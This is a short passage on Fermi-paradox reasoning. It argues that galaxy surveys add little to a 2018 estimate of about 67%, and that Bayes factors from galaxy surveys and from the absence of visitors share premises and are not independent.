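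Even a limit of one in a million galaxies would add little to the 2018 calculation. Increasing the number of galaxies in the infrared update from 100,000 to a million leaves the result at about 67%, because the remaining doubt is about whether such civilizations are possible. The argument from surveys of other galaxies also depends on some of the same premises as the argument from our own Solar System. If nobody can cross interstellar space, neither the absence of visitors nor the ordinary appearance of other galaxies is evidence that intelligence is rare, so multiplying their Bayes factors as if they were independent would be a mistake.
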